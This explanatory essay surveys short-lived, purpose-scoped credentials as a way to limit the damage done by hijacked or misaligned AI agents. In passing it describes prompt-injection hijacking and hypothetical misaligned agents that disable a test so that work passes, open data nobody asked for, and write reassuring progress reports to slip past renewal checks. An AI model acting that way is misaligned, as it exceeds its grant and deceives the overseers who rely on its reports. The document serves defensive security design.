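# Purpose-bound and expiring credentials as a limit on autonomous AI agents

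## What a purpose-bound, expiring credential is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing code, querying a database or sending mail, and other software carries them out. Most systems an agent would act on first require a *credential*, which is data the system accepts as proof that the holder may act, such as a token, key or certificate. A purpose-bound, expiring credential covers one stated task and stops working after a short time. The rationale is that an agent that goes wrong will do less damage if it can do fewer things and has only a few minutes to do them.

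Suppose a company's online shop has started charging some customers twice, and a manager asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The faulty code is in a repository (a project's store of files and their history) called "billing", one of a few hundred that the company keeps with a code-hosting service. The company could give the agent an administrator key, which never expires and opens every repository and the account settings. Or it could give the agent a token that only permits reading and changing files in "billing" and expires after 15 minutes. An agent that works fast enough can fix the bug with either one, but the token limits what else it could do.

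Real products offer close versions of both options. GitHub (2022) described its older "classic" tokens as reaching every repository the user could reach and "allowed to live forever" when it announced a more finely adjustable kind of token for its code-hosting service. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* now recommends adding an expiry date. An app can also request a GitHub token limited to named repositories and permissions. The token expires after one hour. If the request names no repositories, the token covers all those open to that installation of the app. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lets a program take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, for as little as fifteen minutes, though the default is an hour.

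### From the model's proposal to the action

The model only produces text. Some of that text is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a request to write a particular file in a particular repository. Other software reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. As Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." For the billing bug, the software runs the operation by sending the code host a message with the credential attached. The host checks that the credential is genuine, has not expired and covers this operation on this repository. Then it writes the file or refuses.

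In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) base their review of 89 sources on this division of labour. They treat the model's output as an input to the decision about what to allow, never as the decision itself. In practice, an agent with a command line may find the token in a file on its machine and use it to send requests that the surrounding software never screened. The code host would still apply the token's limits because it checks them itself, but no such check would enforce a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to stay inside "billing".

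*Authority* here means the set of actions that a system will carry out for an agent at a given moment. *Scope* means the actions and resources that one credential permits, stated so that a machine can check them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a formal model of how authority spreads through distributed systems, represents the scope of a token *t* as a set of pairs, Priv(*t*) ⊆ *O* × *R*, where each pair joins an object to a right over it. The billing token's scope has two pairs, (billing, read) and (billing, write), and whoever has the token can exercise both rights. An agent with several credentials has the union of their scopes, so a company that issues the 15-minute token but leaves the administrator key in the same folder has not limited the agent's authority.

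A credential's *lifetime* runs from its issue to its expiry. An agent that needs more time must obtain *renewal*, which is fresh authority to continue. Renewal comes from the *issuer*, the trusted service that decides on requests and creates credentials. A *lease* is authority that is granted for a fixed period and lapses unless someone renews it. Renewal can have its own time limit. In Oracle's example from Kerberos, a network login system, a ticket lasts one hour and its holder can renew it for up to ten hours. Microsoft explains that the first ticket carries a second, final expiry time, which the issuer checks at every renewal.

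*Revocation* is the withdrawal of authority before its expiry. It is awkward because somebody has to notice a reason for it and every service that would accept the credential has to be told. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), point out that letting a user finish may expose data that the owner has just realised is sensitive, while cutting the user off at once may wreck the work. For long chains of agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that a revocation in mid-task must stop the agents, so a check at the start is not enough. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* lists as an advantage of short-lived credentials that they expire on their own, so nobody has to revoke them once they are no longer needed.

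The administrator key gives the agent *standing privilege*, authority that it holds all the time, even when it has no bug to fix. The alternative is *just-in-time access*, which means granting authority when a task needs it and removing it afterwards. Companies did this for their human administrators before they had agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes existing tools that grant time-limited credentials on request, after a person or an automated workflow approves. Surapani and colleagues think standing privilege suits agents especially badly, because an agent works out which tool or file it needs only during the task. But this also makes it hard for the issuer of a just-in-time credential to predict what the agent will need, and the issuer may well grant too little access.

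### Who, what and for how long

Who may use a credential, what it permits, and how long it lasts are independent restrictions, though people often confuse them. An ordinary key is a *bearer* secret, which means that anyone who has it can use it, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief. Some tokens also require the caller to prove control of a separate secret key. This makes a stolen copy much less useful but does not change what the token permits.

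*Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes a ticket that names one client and one server and has a limited lifetime, but does not list permitted actions. The server uses the ticket to identify the caller, then determines what that caller may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for agents between authentication, which confirms an identity, and authorisation, which determines what that identity may do.

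| Credential | Who may use it | What it permits | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic GitHub token | Anyone with a copy | Broad permissions on every repository the user can reach | No limit unless the user sets one |
| GitHub app token | Anyone with a copy | Chosen repositories and permissions | 1 hour |
| Kerberos login ticket, 1988 | One named client that also has the matching key | Requests for tickets to other services | 8 hours |
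| Billing token of the example | Anyone with a copy | Reading and writing in one repository | 15 minutes |

Each restriction protects against a different kind of misuse. Someone who copies the billing token from a log file can use it until it expires, unless the token is tied to the agent's own key. Tying it to the key does not help when an attacker steers the agent itself, because the agent still has the key.

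### Scope and purpose

A *declared purpose* is the stated task for which someone requests or issues a credential, such as "Fix the double charging". "Read and write files in billing" is a scope. A code host can check a request against a list of repositories, but it can't check whether the request serves the declared purpose. Suppose the agent uploads one change that stops the double charging and another that copies customers' card numbers to an outside address. The host accepts both because both are writes to files in "billing".

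Surapani and colleagues give the example of `files.read`, a common web permission. It doesn't specify which documents the task needs, who may receive them, or when the task is over. Someone therefore has to translate the purpose into a scope. South and colleagues propose that the user write a sentence describing the access, such as one that gives the agent a project's directories but not the financial folders. A language model turns the sentence into formal rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. South and colleagues want enforcement to rely on lists of resources because conventional software can check them reliably, whereas a phrase like "sensitive data" changes meaning with context.

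Once the stated purpose has been translated into access rules, only those rules constrain the agent. A credential is therefore purpose-bound only in the sense that the purpose determined its scope, and the scope matches the purpose only as well as the translation does. Newer formats narrow the gap by letting an issuer write much finer scopes, down to the details of a single transaction. However, Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing a human-approved purpose in a form that the receiving service could enforce.

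The gap divides the possible damage into two kinds. An *out-of-scope action* is one the current credential does not permit, such as deleting the payroll repository with the billing token, and the host refuses it. *In-scope harm* is done entirely through actions the credential permits. The card-number code is an example, and it passes every check.

### Hijacked agents and misaligned agents

A *hijacked agent* is one that an outsider steers, usually by *prompt injection*. The attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. A customer's comment on the bug report could contain such instructions. The agent has to read the report to do its job, and it receives both the comment and the manager's request as text. Surapani and colleagues point out that a mailbox or a web page is thus both a resource that the agent needs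 permission to read and a source of untrusted instructions.

Computer security has an older name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy". Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

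Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler served two masters, with some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two apart. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody widened the grant. *Proof-of-Continuity* turns the story into a definition. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

1. *U* lacks the privilege: (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*).
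2. *D* has it: (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*).
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence, *D* exercises the privilege.

In this example, *U* is the author of the malicious comment and *D* is the agent. If the agent holds the administrator key, the second condition is true for every repository the company owns, whereas the billing token makes it true only for "billing". The narrower credential therefore limits where the trick can work, but does not help the model recognise it. Inside "billing", the definition still applies in full. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this remaining case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

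A *misaligned agent* acts against the wishes of those it works for because of its own aims or judgement, without an outsider's involvement. The billing agent might decide that the quickest way to satisfy its instructions is to switch off the test that detects double charges, or it might look in the payment database for records that nobody asked it to open. Hardy's story does not fit this case, since there is no *U* and nobody is confused. South and colleagues still expect permissions on resources to constrain an agent that is "tricked or misaligned", because the check is the same whatever caused the request. Their argument is sound for out-of-scope actions, provided that the agent cannot obtain a wider credential, but it is not a measurement. A misaligned agent may also help write the declaration on which its next credential depends.

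### Older ideas behind the credential

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to an object. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file instead of just its name, a user without access to the billing file would have had none to give. The idea was already two decades old. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design that gave each running program a list of the objects it could reach and its rights over each. A program could start a subordinate program with an empty list and then copy in chosen entries from its own. This was useful for debugging because a user could run an untested procedure without risking everything else, much as a user today can give an agent access to a single repository to fix a single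 bug.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the general rule of *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accident or error, but they added that having fewer privileged programs leaves fewer to examine when something goes wrong. The rule sets no explicit time limit, but a privilege is no longer necessary once the job ends.

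Kerberos added an expiry time to the credential, which it calls a ticket. It went into production at MIT in 1986 and by early 1988 served 5,000 users on 650 workstations, many of them public machines where people walked off without logging out. Miller (1988), one of its designers, explained on the project's mailing list that they kept ticket lifetimes short for this reason, and that Kerberos had no way to revoke a ticket once issued. Steiner and colleagues called the choice of lifetime a trade-off between security and convenience, because a user whose ticket expired had to type the password again. Miller thought it reasonable to ask a researcher to log in once a day, but an agent whose credential expires two hours into a repair may have nobody there to renew it.

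*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* observes that classical capability systems trust the holder to keep its own credentials and to narrow them before passing them on. A model that may follow instructions in a bug report is hard to trust with this, so current proposals have a separate issuer narrow the credentials.

### The question and the evidence

Issuing an agent's credentials for one declared task and a short time is meant to limit the damage if the agent is hijacked or misaligned. Five kinds of evidence bear on how much damage this prevents. Theory can show what follows if services enforce scope and expiry as described, but not whether they do. Specifications and official guidance describe what a conforming system should do, which may differ from what companies run. Controlled experiments can measure the effect of a limit, but only for the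 tasks, models and attacks tested. Observation of deployed systems shows how many agents still have close to administrator-level access. Incident reports prove that failures can happen outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people rarely report attacks that an expired token stopped.

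## What a short lifetime can limit in theory

The case for authority that lapses by itself comes from research on shared files. In the 1980s, a workstation would often keep its own copy of a file from a central server so that it didn't have to fetch the file at every use. The copy became outdated when somebody changed the original. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that the server attach a lease to each copy. Until the lease ends, the server may not change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or the network is down, the server receives no approval, so it waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. A ten-second lease therefore delays other users by at most ten seconds, while a lease with no end could delay them until somebody repaired the workstation or the network.

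Short leases require more messages, because the workstation has to keep renewing them. If it reads files *R* times a second and its lease lasts *t* seconds, each renewal covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* later ones, so renewal traffic is proportional to 1/(1 + *Rt*). Gray and Cheriton recorded 0.864 reads a second on V, a research operating system. At that rate, a ten-second lease generates about a tenth of the traffic of checking at every read. They calculated that the server's total load would then be within 5% of its load under leases that never end. A one-hour lease could therefore cut the load by at most another 5%, but it could hold up other users 360 times as long. On a slower network, where a round trip takes a tenth of a second, ten-second leases made responses about 10% slower than endless ones, and 30-second leases made them 3.6% slower.

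The lease scheme assumes that workstations are honest and that their clocks are roughly right. A workstation with a slow clock would keep using its copy after the lease had expired on the server. An access token is more robust because the service receiving the request checks the expiry, so a hijacked agent gains nothing by ignoring the time. The check still depends on the service's own clock, and a service that tolerates a minute of clock error accepts every token for a minute past its stated lifetime.

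### Expiry in place of revocation

A similar argument arose over digital certificates, which are signed statements that tie a cryptographic key to a name or a permission. A certificate can become wrong before it expires, for example when its holder leaves the company. Traditionally, the issuer publishes a list of revoked certificates, which everyone who relies on its certificates has to download. Rivest's *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) argues for dropping the lists. Whoever accepts a certificate bears the risk of a mistake, so that party should decide how recent the evidence must be. An electronic lock on a sensitive room may need proof of employment from the past day, which a weekly list cannot supply. The simplest recent proof is a newly issued certificate, which somebody fired yesterday cannot get. Rivest preferred a certificate guaranteed "good until the expiration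 date. Period." to one that is good unless you hear otherwise.

Browser behaviour later gave a practical reason for the same preference. Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues explain in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (2012) that a browser that could not reach the revocation service usually accepted the certificate anyway. This was more or less unavoidable, because a traveller paying for airport internet needs to load the payment page before any revocation service is reachable. But it also let an attacker who blocked the check keep using a revoked certificate until it expired, since expiry doesn't depend on a message getting through.

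Topalovic and colleagues proposed certificates that last four days. Browsers already stored answers from revocation services for about that long, so expiry would work roughly as fast as revocation did in practice. A website would fetch a new certificate every day, which would leave a few days to fix a failed renewal. The issuer would revoke a certificate by refusing the website's next request for a new one.

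Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, now offers something close to this. Its six-day certificates last 160 hours, and McPherrin (2026) calls revocation "an unreliable system" in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, left the addresses of revocation services out of these certificates. The default lifetime is still 90 days and will fall to 45 over the next few years. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make six days the default, because many sites have not fully automated renewal. Here too, shorter lifetimes increase renewal traffic. In a 2024 announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let's Encrypt*, the issuer considered that it might have to issue 20 times as many certificates.

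Rivest made an exception for stolen keys. If a thief copies an employee's key, the employee still works for the company, so an issuer that checks only employment will keep renewing the certificate. Rivest therefore proposed a separate bureau to collect reports of stolen keys and certify that it had received none about a given key. An AI agent hijacked by an outsider presents the same difficulty, because its task is still open and it is still the agent the company assigned.

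### How long a stolen token stays useful

If a thief copies a token with lifetime *L* when it is at age *A*, and has no way to renew it, the token remains useful to the thief for *L* − *A*. The worst case is *L*, when the theft comes immediately after issue. If the theft is equally likely at every moment of the token's life, the average is *L*/2.

The average depends on that assumption about timing. Topalovic and colleagues cite a study in which more than 30% of certificate revocations happened within two days of issue, at a time when certificates commonly lasted a year or more. Those revocations had many causes besides theft, but such early revocations are a reason to plan for *L* and treat *L*/2 as a rough guide.

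Revocation can end the exposure sooner. If *D* is the time from the theft until somebody notices and the services start refusing the token, the exposure lasts for *D* or the time left on the token, whichever is shorter. For a theft at a random moment in the token's lifetime *L*, the average exposure is *D* − *D*²/(2*L*) when *D* is at most *L*, and *L*/2 when *D* is longer.

| Time until revocation takes effect | Average exposure, 5-minute token | Average exposure, 1-hour token |
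|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 54 seconds | 59.5 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 9 minutes 10 seconds |
| 1 day, or never | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes |

A short lifetime helps most where detection is slow. If a credential is revoked within a minute of the start of misuse, cutting its lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the average time it can be misused by only about five seconds.

Revocation within a minute is possible in favourable conditions. In one trial in *Optional Traps* (2026), attacking agents found a decoy credential with no legitimate use. The gateway revoked access for three of the agents when they first used the decoy, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving it, and refused their 58 later requests. This was a very small test, and a decoy catches only agents that use it. In another trial, a legitimate agent that already held the right key used the "leaked" one instead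 and lost its access.

*AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for agent credentials, uses signed tokens that a service can authenticate without contacting the issuer. A token's signature remains valid after revocation, so a gateway must also check the current revocation record before each action. If a service checks only the signature and expiry time, *D* has no effect and the exposure lasts until the token expires.

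### An agent that can renew

Unlike someone who steals only a token, a hijacked agent can usually request another from the issuer. The attacker keeps access until the issuer refuses a request and the last token expires. If the issuer renews automatically for any agent whose task is open, a five-minute token gives the attacker as much time as one that lasts all day. The same applies to an outsider who steals the means of renewal along with the token.

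Renewal helps only when the issuer checks something that may have changed. Suppose the manager notices strange commits from the billing agent three hours after the hijack and closes the task. If the issuer checks for an open task at each renewal, the agent stops when its current token expires, which takes an average of two and a half minutes with five-minute tokens and half an hour with one-hour tokens. For an agent that can renew, a shorter lifetime makes a decision to stop it take effect sooner, but it doesn't shorten the three hours before the manager noticed.

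The issuer could also look for signs of trouble itself, for instance by comparing the agent's recent requests with its task. If each such check catches a hijacked agent with probability *p*, independently of the earlier checks, the agent gets through (1 − *p*)/*p* renewals on average before a refusal. Adding the half-lifetime that remained when the hijack began gives an average exposure of

*L*/2 + *L*(1 − *p*)/*p* = *L*(1/*p* − 1/2).

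With a check that works one time in ten, this comes to 47.5 minutes for a five-minute token and nine and a half hours for a one-hour token. More frequent checks help under these assumptions, but it is generous to assume the checks are independent, because a check that reads the same evidence by the same method will tend to repeat its mistake. If the evidence is a progress report that the agent writes, a misaligned agent can make every report reassuring. *p* then stays near zero, and the token's lifetime hardly matters.

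Renewal can also force an attacker to take a new risk. Topalovic and colleagues consider an intruder who breaks into a certificate issuer once. If the issuer's hardware will only sign certificates that last a few days, and browsers accept only short-lived ones for the sites concerned, the intruder has to break in again to continue, with another chance of being caught. An attacker who hijacks an agent normally doesn't face this obstacle, because the agent already has a way to renew its credentials.

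### Counting actions instead of minutes

A program can do much more than a person in five minutes. If an agent made ten calls a second and the service had no rate limit, it could make 3,000 calls before a five-minute credential expired.

| Token | Most calls before it stops working | Average if stolen at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use | 1 | 1 if unspent, otherwise 0 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 1,500 |
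| 15 minutes (the billing token) | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 18,000 |

A token that lasts *L* seconds allows at most *rL* calls at a rate of *r* calls a second. A limit of *b* calls is tighter whenever *b* is less than *rL*, which for the five-minute token at 10 calls a second means any limit below 3,000. A call limit helps most when each action does harm by itself and the task needs a small, known number of actions. For example, paying one supplier takes one payment. A token for that payment should also fix the amount, because a single payment could empty the account.

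Elsewhere, limiting the number of uses is less helpful. Nobody knows in advance how many files an agent must read to find the double-charging bug, so a limit may be tight enough to stop legitimate work or too loose to restrict much. A single permitted write is also enough to plant the code that copies customers' card numbers. It makes sense to limit both the count and the time, because an unused single-use token with no expiry date can sit in a log file for a year and still work when someone finds it. *AGENTCAP* puts an expiry time and a call budget in the same token.

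A limit on the number of uses is harder to enforce than an expiry time. A service can check an expiry time against its own clock, but anyone can copy a signed token, and a service that receives one copy can't tell whether the others have been used elsewhere. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, 2007) addresses this by having each credential name a *ratifier*, a server that counts uses and must approve each one. The paper's central requirement, Bounded Use, is that a credential issued for *n* uses supports at most *n* uses across the whole system, however many copies exist. Every use therefore needs a working connection to the ratifier.

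Bowers and colleagues also had to decide when a credential counts as used. In their system, a client assembles credentials into a formal proof that it may have access. They count the use after the client has found a complete proof and before the service checks it. Counting a credential as soon as the search for a proof tries it would waste most credentials, because the search runs into many dead ends. Counting it when the service checks the proof would make the same proof valid at one moment and invalid the next. They also wanted to keep clients from losing a credential and getting nothing in return, as when a cinema customer pays but gets no ticket.

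Lost replies are especially troublesome with agents because agents try again. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe an agent whose user approves one transfer of $500. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks the issuer again. If the issuer records only that the first token is spent, it will create a second one, and the user will pay twice even though each token worked only once.

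Xu and colleagues tested how often agents ask for the same action again. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three repetitions, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. An issuer that tracked only individual tokens issued a new one every time. Because the outcomes were deliberately ambiguous, the figures don't show how often real agents pay twice, but they do show that agents can repeat a request without an attacker's involvement.

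The remedy is for the issuer to keep a lasting record of the user's approval, the exact action and the number of times it may happen. In CapLease, the system built by Xu and colleagues, a repeated request leads back to the same record. Before sending an approved action, CapLease marks it as prepared and gives it a fixed reference number. After a crash it retries under the same number, and a service that recognises the number returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Over 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process, Xu and colleagues found no duplicate payment or other effect as long as the service recognised repeats. If the service doesn't recognise them, CapLease still limits how many actions it admits, but not how many take effect. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection came from the issuer's records rather than the form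 of the token.

That memory depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers wrongly marked actions with side effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. The system must also recognise the same action when it is worded differently. In a separate test, a crude comparison missed 13.9% of equivalent calls, and rules written for each tool cut the miss rate to 0.9%.

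Delegation can also let agents exceed a limit on calls. *AGENTCAP* requires that a token derived from another have no larger call budget, no later expiry and less room for further delegation. Because these rules apply to each derived token separately, by themselves they would let a token with ten calls produce three more with ten calls each. CapLease prevents this by deducting a derived token's budget from its parent's.

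### What continues after expiry

An expired token stops the agent from making new requests with it. Work that a service has already accepted may continue, because many services check authority when a request arrives and do not check again when they carry it out. Four things can outlast the billing agent's 15 minutes:

- A queued job, such as a bulk refund that is waiting its turn when the token expires.
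- A scheduled task. The agent may commit a script that the company's servers then run every night under their own authority.
- A derived credential, if the token's scope allows the agent to create keys. A five-minute token that can create a permanent key has no effective time limit.
- A prepared operation, such as a payment for which the bank has reserved the money and which needs only a final confirmation.

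*When Does Authorization End?* (2026) examines this gap inside individual services. Even after news of a withdrawal has reached every part of a system, work accepted earlier can still produce an effect that the new rules forbid. In Kafka, a widely used message system, even a correct proof that authority had ended could fail to cover the step that adds a message to the permanent log. The paper therefore counts a line of authority as ended only when it can produce no new authority and nothing it has already produced can still lead to a forbidden effect. In the case studied, the service met both conditions by blocking new use and dealing with the earlier work still in progress, without having to block unrelated work.

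### Proving that an agent's authority has ended

An agent that uses several services leaves work in several places. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what it would take to prove that none of this work can still have an effect. In its opening counterexample, a shared worker program serves two people, A and B, who have each given it authority separately. Work for A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The company then cancels A's task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. All three steps succeed, but the message is already in the queue, and the worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

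Shutting down the worker would also stop B's legitimate work, but leaving it running could let A's leftover job go ahead under cover of B's authority. Zhu and Wang want A's authority to end everywhere while B's continues. They call this state *root-scoped quiescence*, where the "root" is the original grant of authority, in this case A's.

Their protocol begins with a *root cut*, a permanent entry in the issuer's ledger that retires A's grant. From then on, the issuer refuses to create, delegate or enlarge any authority that depends on that grant. The cut doesn't reach work that other services have already accepted, so each service sets up a *fence*, a check at the last point where it can still refuse an action. Once the fence is up, the service rejects anything that relies on the retired grant. For each action it accepted earlier, the service issues a receipt placing the acceptance before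 the fence and shows that the action can't lead to further ones. Each service orders events by its own log, so the protocol never has to compare different companies' clocks.

A job may continue if B's grant is sufficient by itself, but not if the job needed both A and B. To continue the job, the system must make a new authorisation decision and explicitly switch the job to B's current grant, without widening what the job may do.

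Messages between services must be tracked separately, because one service may correctly report that it has no work left just after sending a message, and another may correctly report the same just before receiving it. The protocol gives every message an identity and requires a final record that the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. The receiving service must account for each accepted message as a job.

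A verifier uses this evidence to reach one of three results. *Quiescent* means the evidence is complete and no listed service can accept another action under the retired grant. *Not-Quiescent* means the verifier has found live work, such as an open job or a message with no final record. *Indeterminate* means evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes either of the other results to *Quiescent*.

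The main theorem is that the verifier never issues a false Quiescent certificate, given nine assumptions. The most demanding assumptions concern completeness. The company must list every service, channel and outlet that the agent's work could reach, and record which grant each job relies on. Every listed service must have a working fence, and the ledger must survive crashes without losing entries. Two more assumptions, that the services eventually respond and that the remaining work is finite, are needed to prove that a certificate will eventually arrive. The certificate does not undo anything a service accepted before its fence went up.

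Zhu and Wang also prove that a company cannot make up for a service that reveals too little. If the service offers neither a complete list of its jobs nor a fence, any verifier receives the same evidence whether the service has no work left or holds a delayed job that will send a payment tomorrow. The verifier must therefore give the same answer in both cases. If it answers Quiescent, it is wrong when the payment is pending, and if it never answers Quiescent, it fails to recognize when the work is finished. Expiry can resolve this only if the service's clock is trustworthy and the time limit also covers any work started with the credential.

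The 17-case test suite ran on a local ledger, with a separate worker process and harmless records in place of real payments. In the central comparison, the researchers intervened after the worker had scheduled an action. The service accepted the action in both cases with cancellation alone, after acknowledging the cancellation, and in the one case with a root cut but no fence. It rejected the action in both cases with a cut and a fence, and rejected it again after a restart and when a second process started from outdated information. All 17 cases ended as the design required, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

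These tests support the claims that the fence is what stops late work and that the program follows its design. They involved no outside provider, so they cannot show how many real services could supply a fence or the evidence the verifier needs. If a service checks a token only on arrival and reports nothing about its queue, the protocol would return Indeterminate after the token expires.

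## What a declared purpose can limit in theory

A credential's short lifetime limits how long an agent can act, while its scope limits what the agent can do in that time. The scope is supposed to follow from the declared purpose. Researchers first worked on enforcing declared purposes to protect personal data, because privacy rules often allow an organisation to use data for some purposes and not others. Under HIPAA, an American law that covers health records, a hospital employee may open a patient's record for treatment but not for gossip.

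Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, proposed that a database attach *intended purposes* to each piece of data and that every request state an *access purpose*. The database releases the data only if the two match. Purposes form a tree, in which general purposes branch into more specific ones. Each label lists some allowed and some prohibited purposes, and an access purpose matches if:

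1. it is an allowed purpose or lies below one in the tree, and
2. it is not a prohibited purpose and does not lie above or below one.

Suppose a customer's label allows direct marketing but prohibits marketing by email. An employee can then get the customer's details for telephone marketing. A request for email marketing fails, and so does a request for direct marketing in general, because that would include email.

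All of this relies on the stated access purpose being true. In Byun and colleagues' design, the employee states the purpose, and the system checks only whether the employee's role may claim it. A company could, for example, let only the e-marketing staff who handle service announcements claim that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. Warehouse staff then couldn't claim it, but a marketer who claims it and copies the address list for a friend would pass every check. *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013) observes that most privacy research had treated purposes as "opaque labels with little or no semantics".

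### When an action is for a purpose

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, even if the plan fails. For example, a physician who orders a test that finds nothing still ordered it for treatment.

The researchers checked this against ordinary usage with a survey about a hospital worker who shares a patient's record under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. Of 187 respondents, 95% said the worker obeyed the rule when the plan was to treat the patient, even though the treatment failed. When the worker's only goal was to cut costs, 71% said the worker broke the rule, even though the treatment succeeded.

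The formal version models planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices with uncertain results. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each result of each action. A purpose *p* supplies a score *r*ₚ(*s*, *a*) for how much action *a* helps in state *s*. Someone who plans only for *p* picks a strategy with the highest expected total

E[Σ γⁱ *r*ₚ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)],

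where *i* counts the steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less. Among strategies with equal totals, the definition rejects any that includes needless extra steps.

### What a log can prove

In the main example, a physician takes an X-ray. It shows the problem 90% of the time, and the physician can diagnose it at once. Otherwise the physician has to send the X-ray away for a special test, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. The physician owns the practice that does the test, and the hospital allows referrals only for treatment.

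A diagnosis scores 12. If each step of delay costs 10%, a diagnosis straight after the X-ray is worth 10.8, and one after a needless referral is worth 9.72. No best plan for treatment therefore includes sending away a clear X-ray. An auditor might find either of two logs:

- **The X-ray was clear and the physician sent it anyway.** No plan for treatment produces this log, so the auditor has proved a violation.
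- **The X-ray was unclear and the physician sent it.** A plan for treatment would produce this log, but a physician who only wanted the fee could have left the same one. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

An auditor can therefore use a log to disprove a claimed purpose, but not to confirm one. Even the disproof depends on the auditor's model, which here includes the assumption that a second opinion never improves a diagnosis.

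Tschantz and colleagues find the inconclusive case tolerable because the physician at least did what treatment required. That is less reassuring when the harm comes after the logged action. Suppose a support agent reads a customer's record to close a ticket. An agent stealing the record would make the same call and receive the same data, so an auditor with only the database log couldn't tell them apart. A log of outgoing messages would help if it showed the agent mailing the record to a stranger, which closing the ticket didn't require. The algorithm in *Privacy through Accountability* automatically checks audit logs for some conditions, such as those about time, but leaves conditions about purpose for someone to check by other means.

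### From a purpose to a limit

A database can't distinguish a read that serves the declared purpose from an identical read that doesn't, so the purpose restrains the agent only once somebody has translated it into things a service can check, such as the operation, the record, the amount or the number of earlier requests. For example, "Close this ticket" might become permission to read one customer's record, make one refund of up to $40 and write to that customer's registered address. Without this translation, the declared purpose may still help an auditor later.

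A purpose label does not reliably limit an agent if it appears only in the prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports a test of three models on 200 adversarial tasks. When only the prompt restricted which tools a model could call, the restriction failed in 4–37% of cases. The failure rate fell to zero when software outside the model hid the forbidden tools and checked each call.

Tschantz and colleagues show how a vague purpose can become a usable rule. A physician with access to a region's medical records could spend an hour reading a stranger's record or studying general medical literature. In their simulations, if the chance of seeing that patient was 1 in 10,000, reading the record counted as treatment only if it helped that patient about 9,700 times as much as studying helped patients in general. Managers could turn this result into a rule that physicians may read a record only if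 they have reason to expect to see the patient. Tschantz, Datta and Wing suggested in an earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), that the main role of a purpose may be to guide people in writing operational rules, which the organisation then enforces.

For some agent tasks, a declared purpose can be translated into an exact limit. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase derives a formula from the task itself, in which the recipient is Citi and the amount is the Citi balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101. A general spending cap is much looser. Under a $500 cap, an agent told to pay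 $100 could pay $499.

This precision depends on the user reviewing the task, the wording being unambiguous, and the service's own language model translating it correctly. Many tasks also have no such formula. For example, nobody can derive the correct code from "Fix the double charging" before the agent has found the bug.

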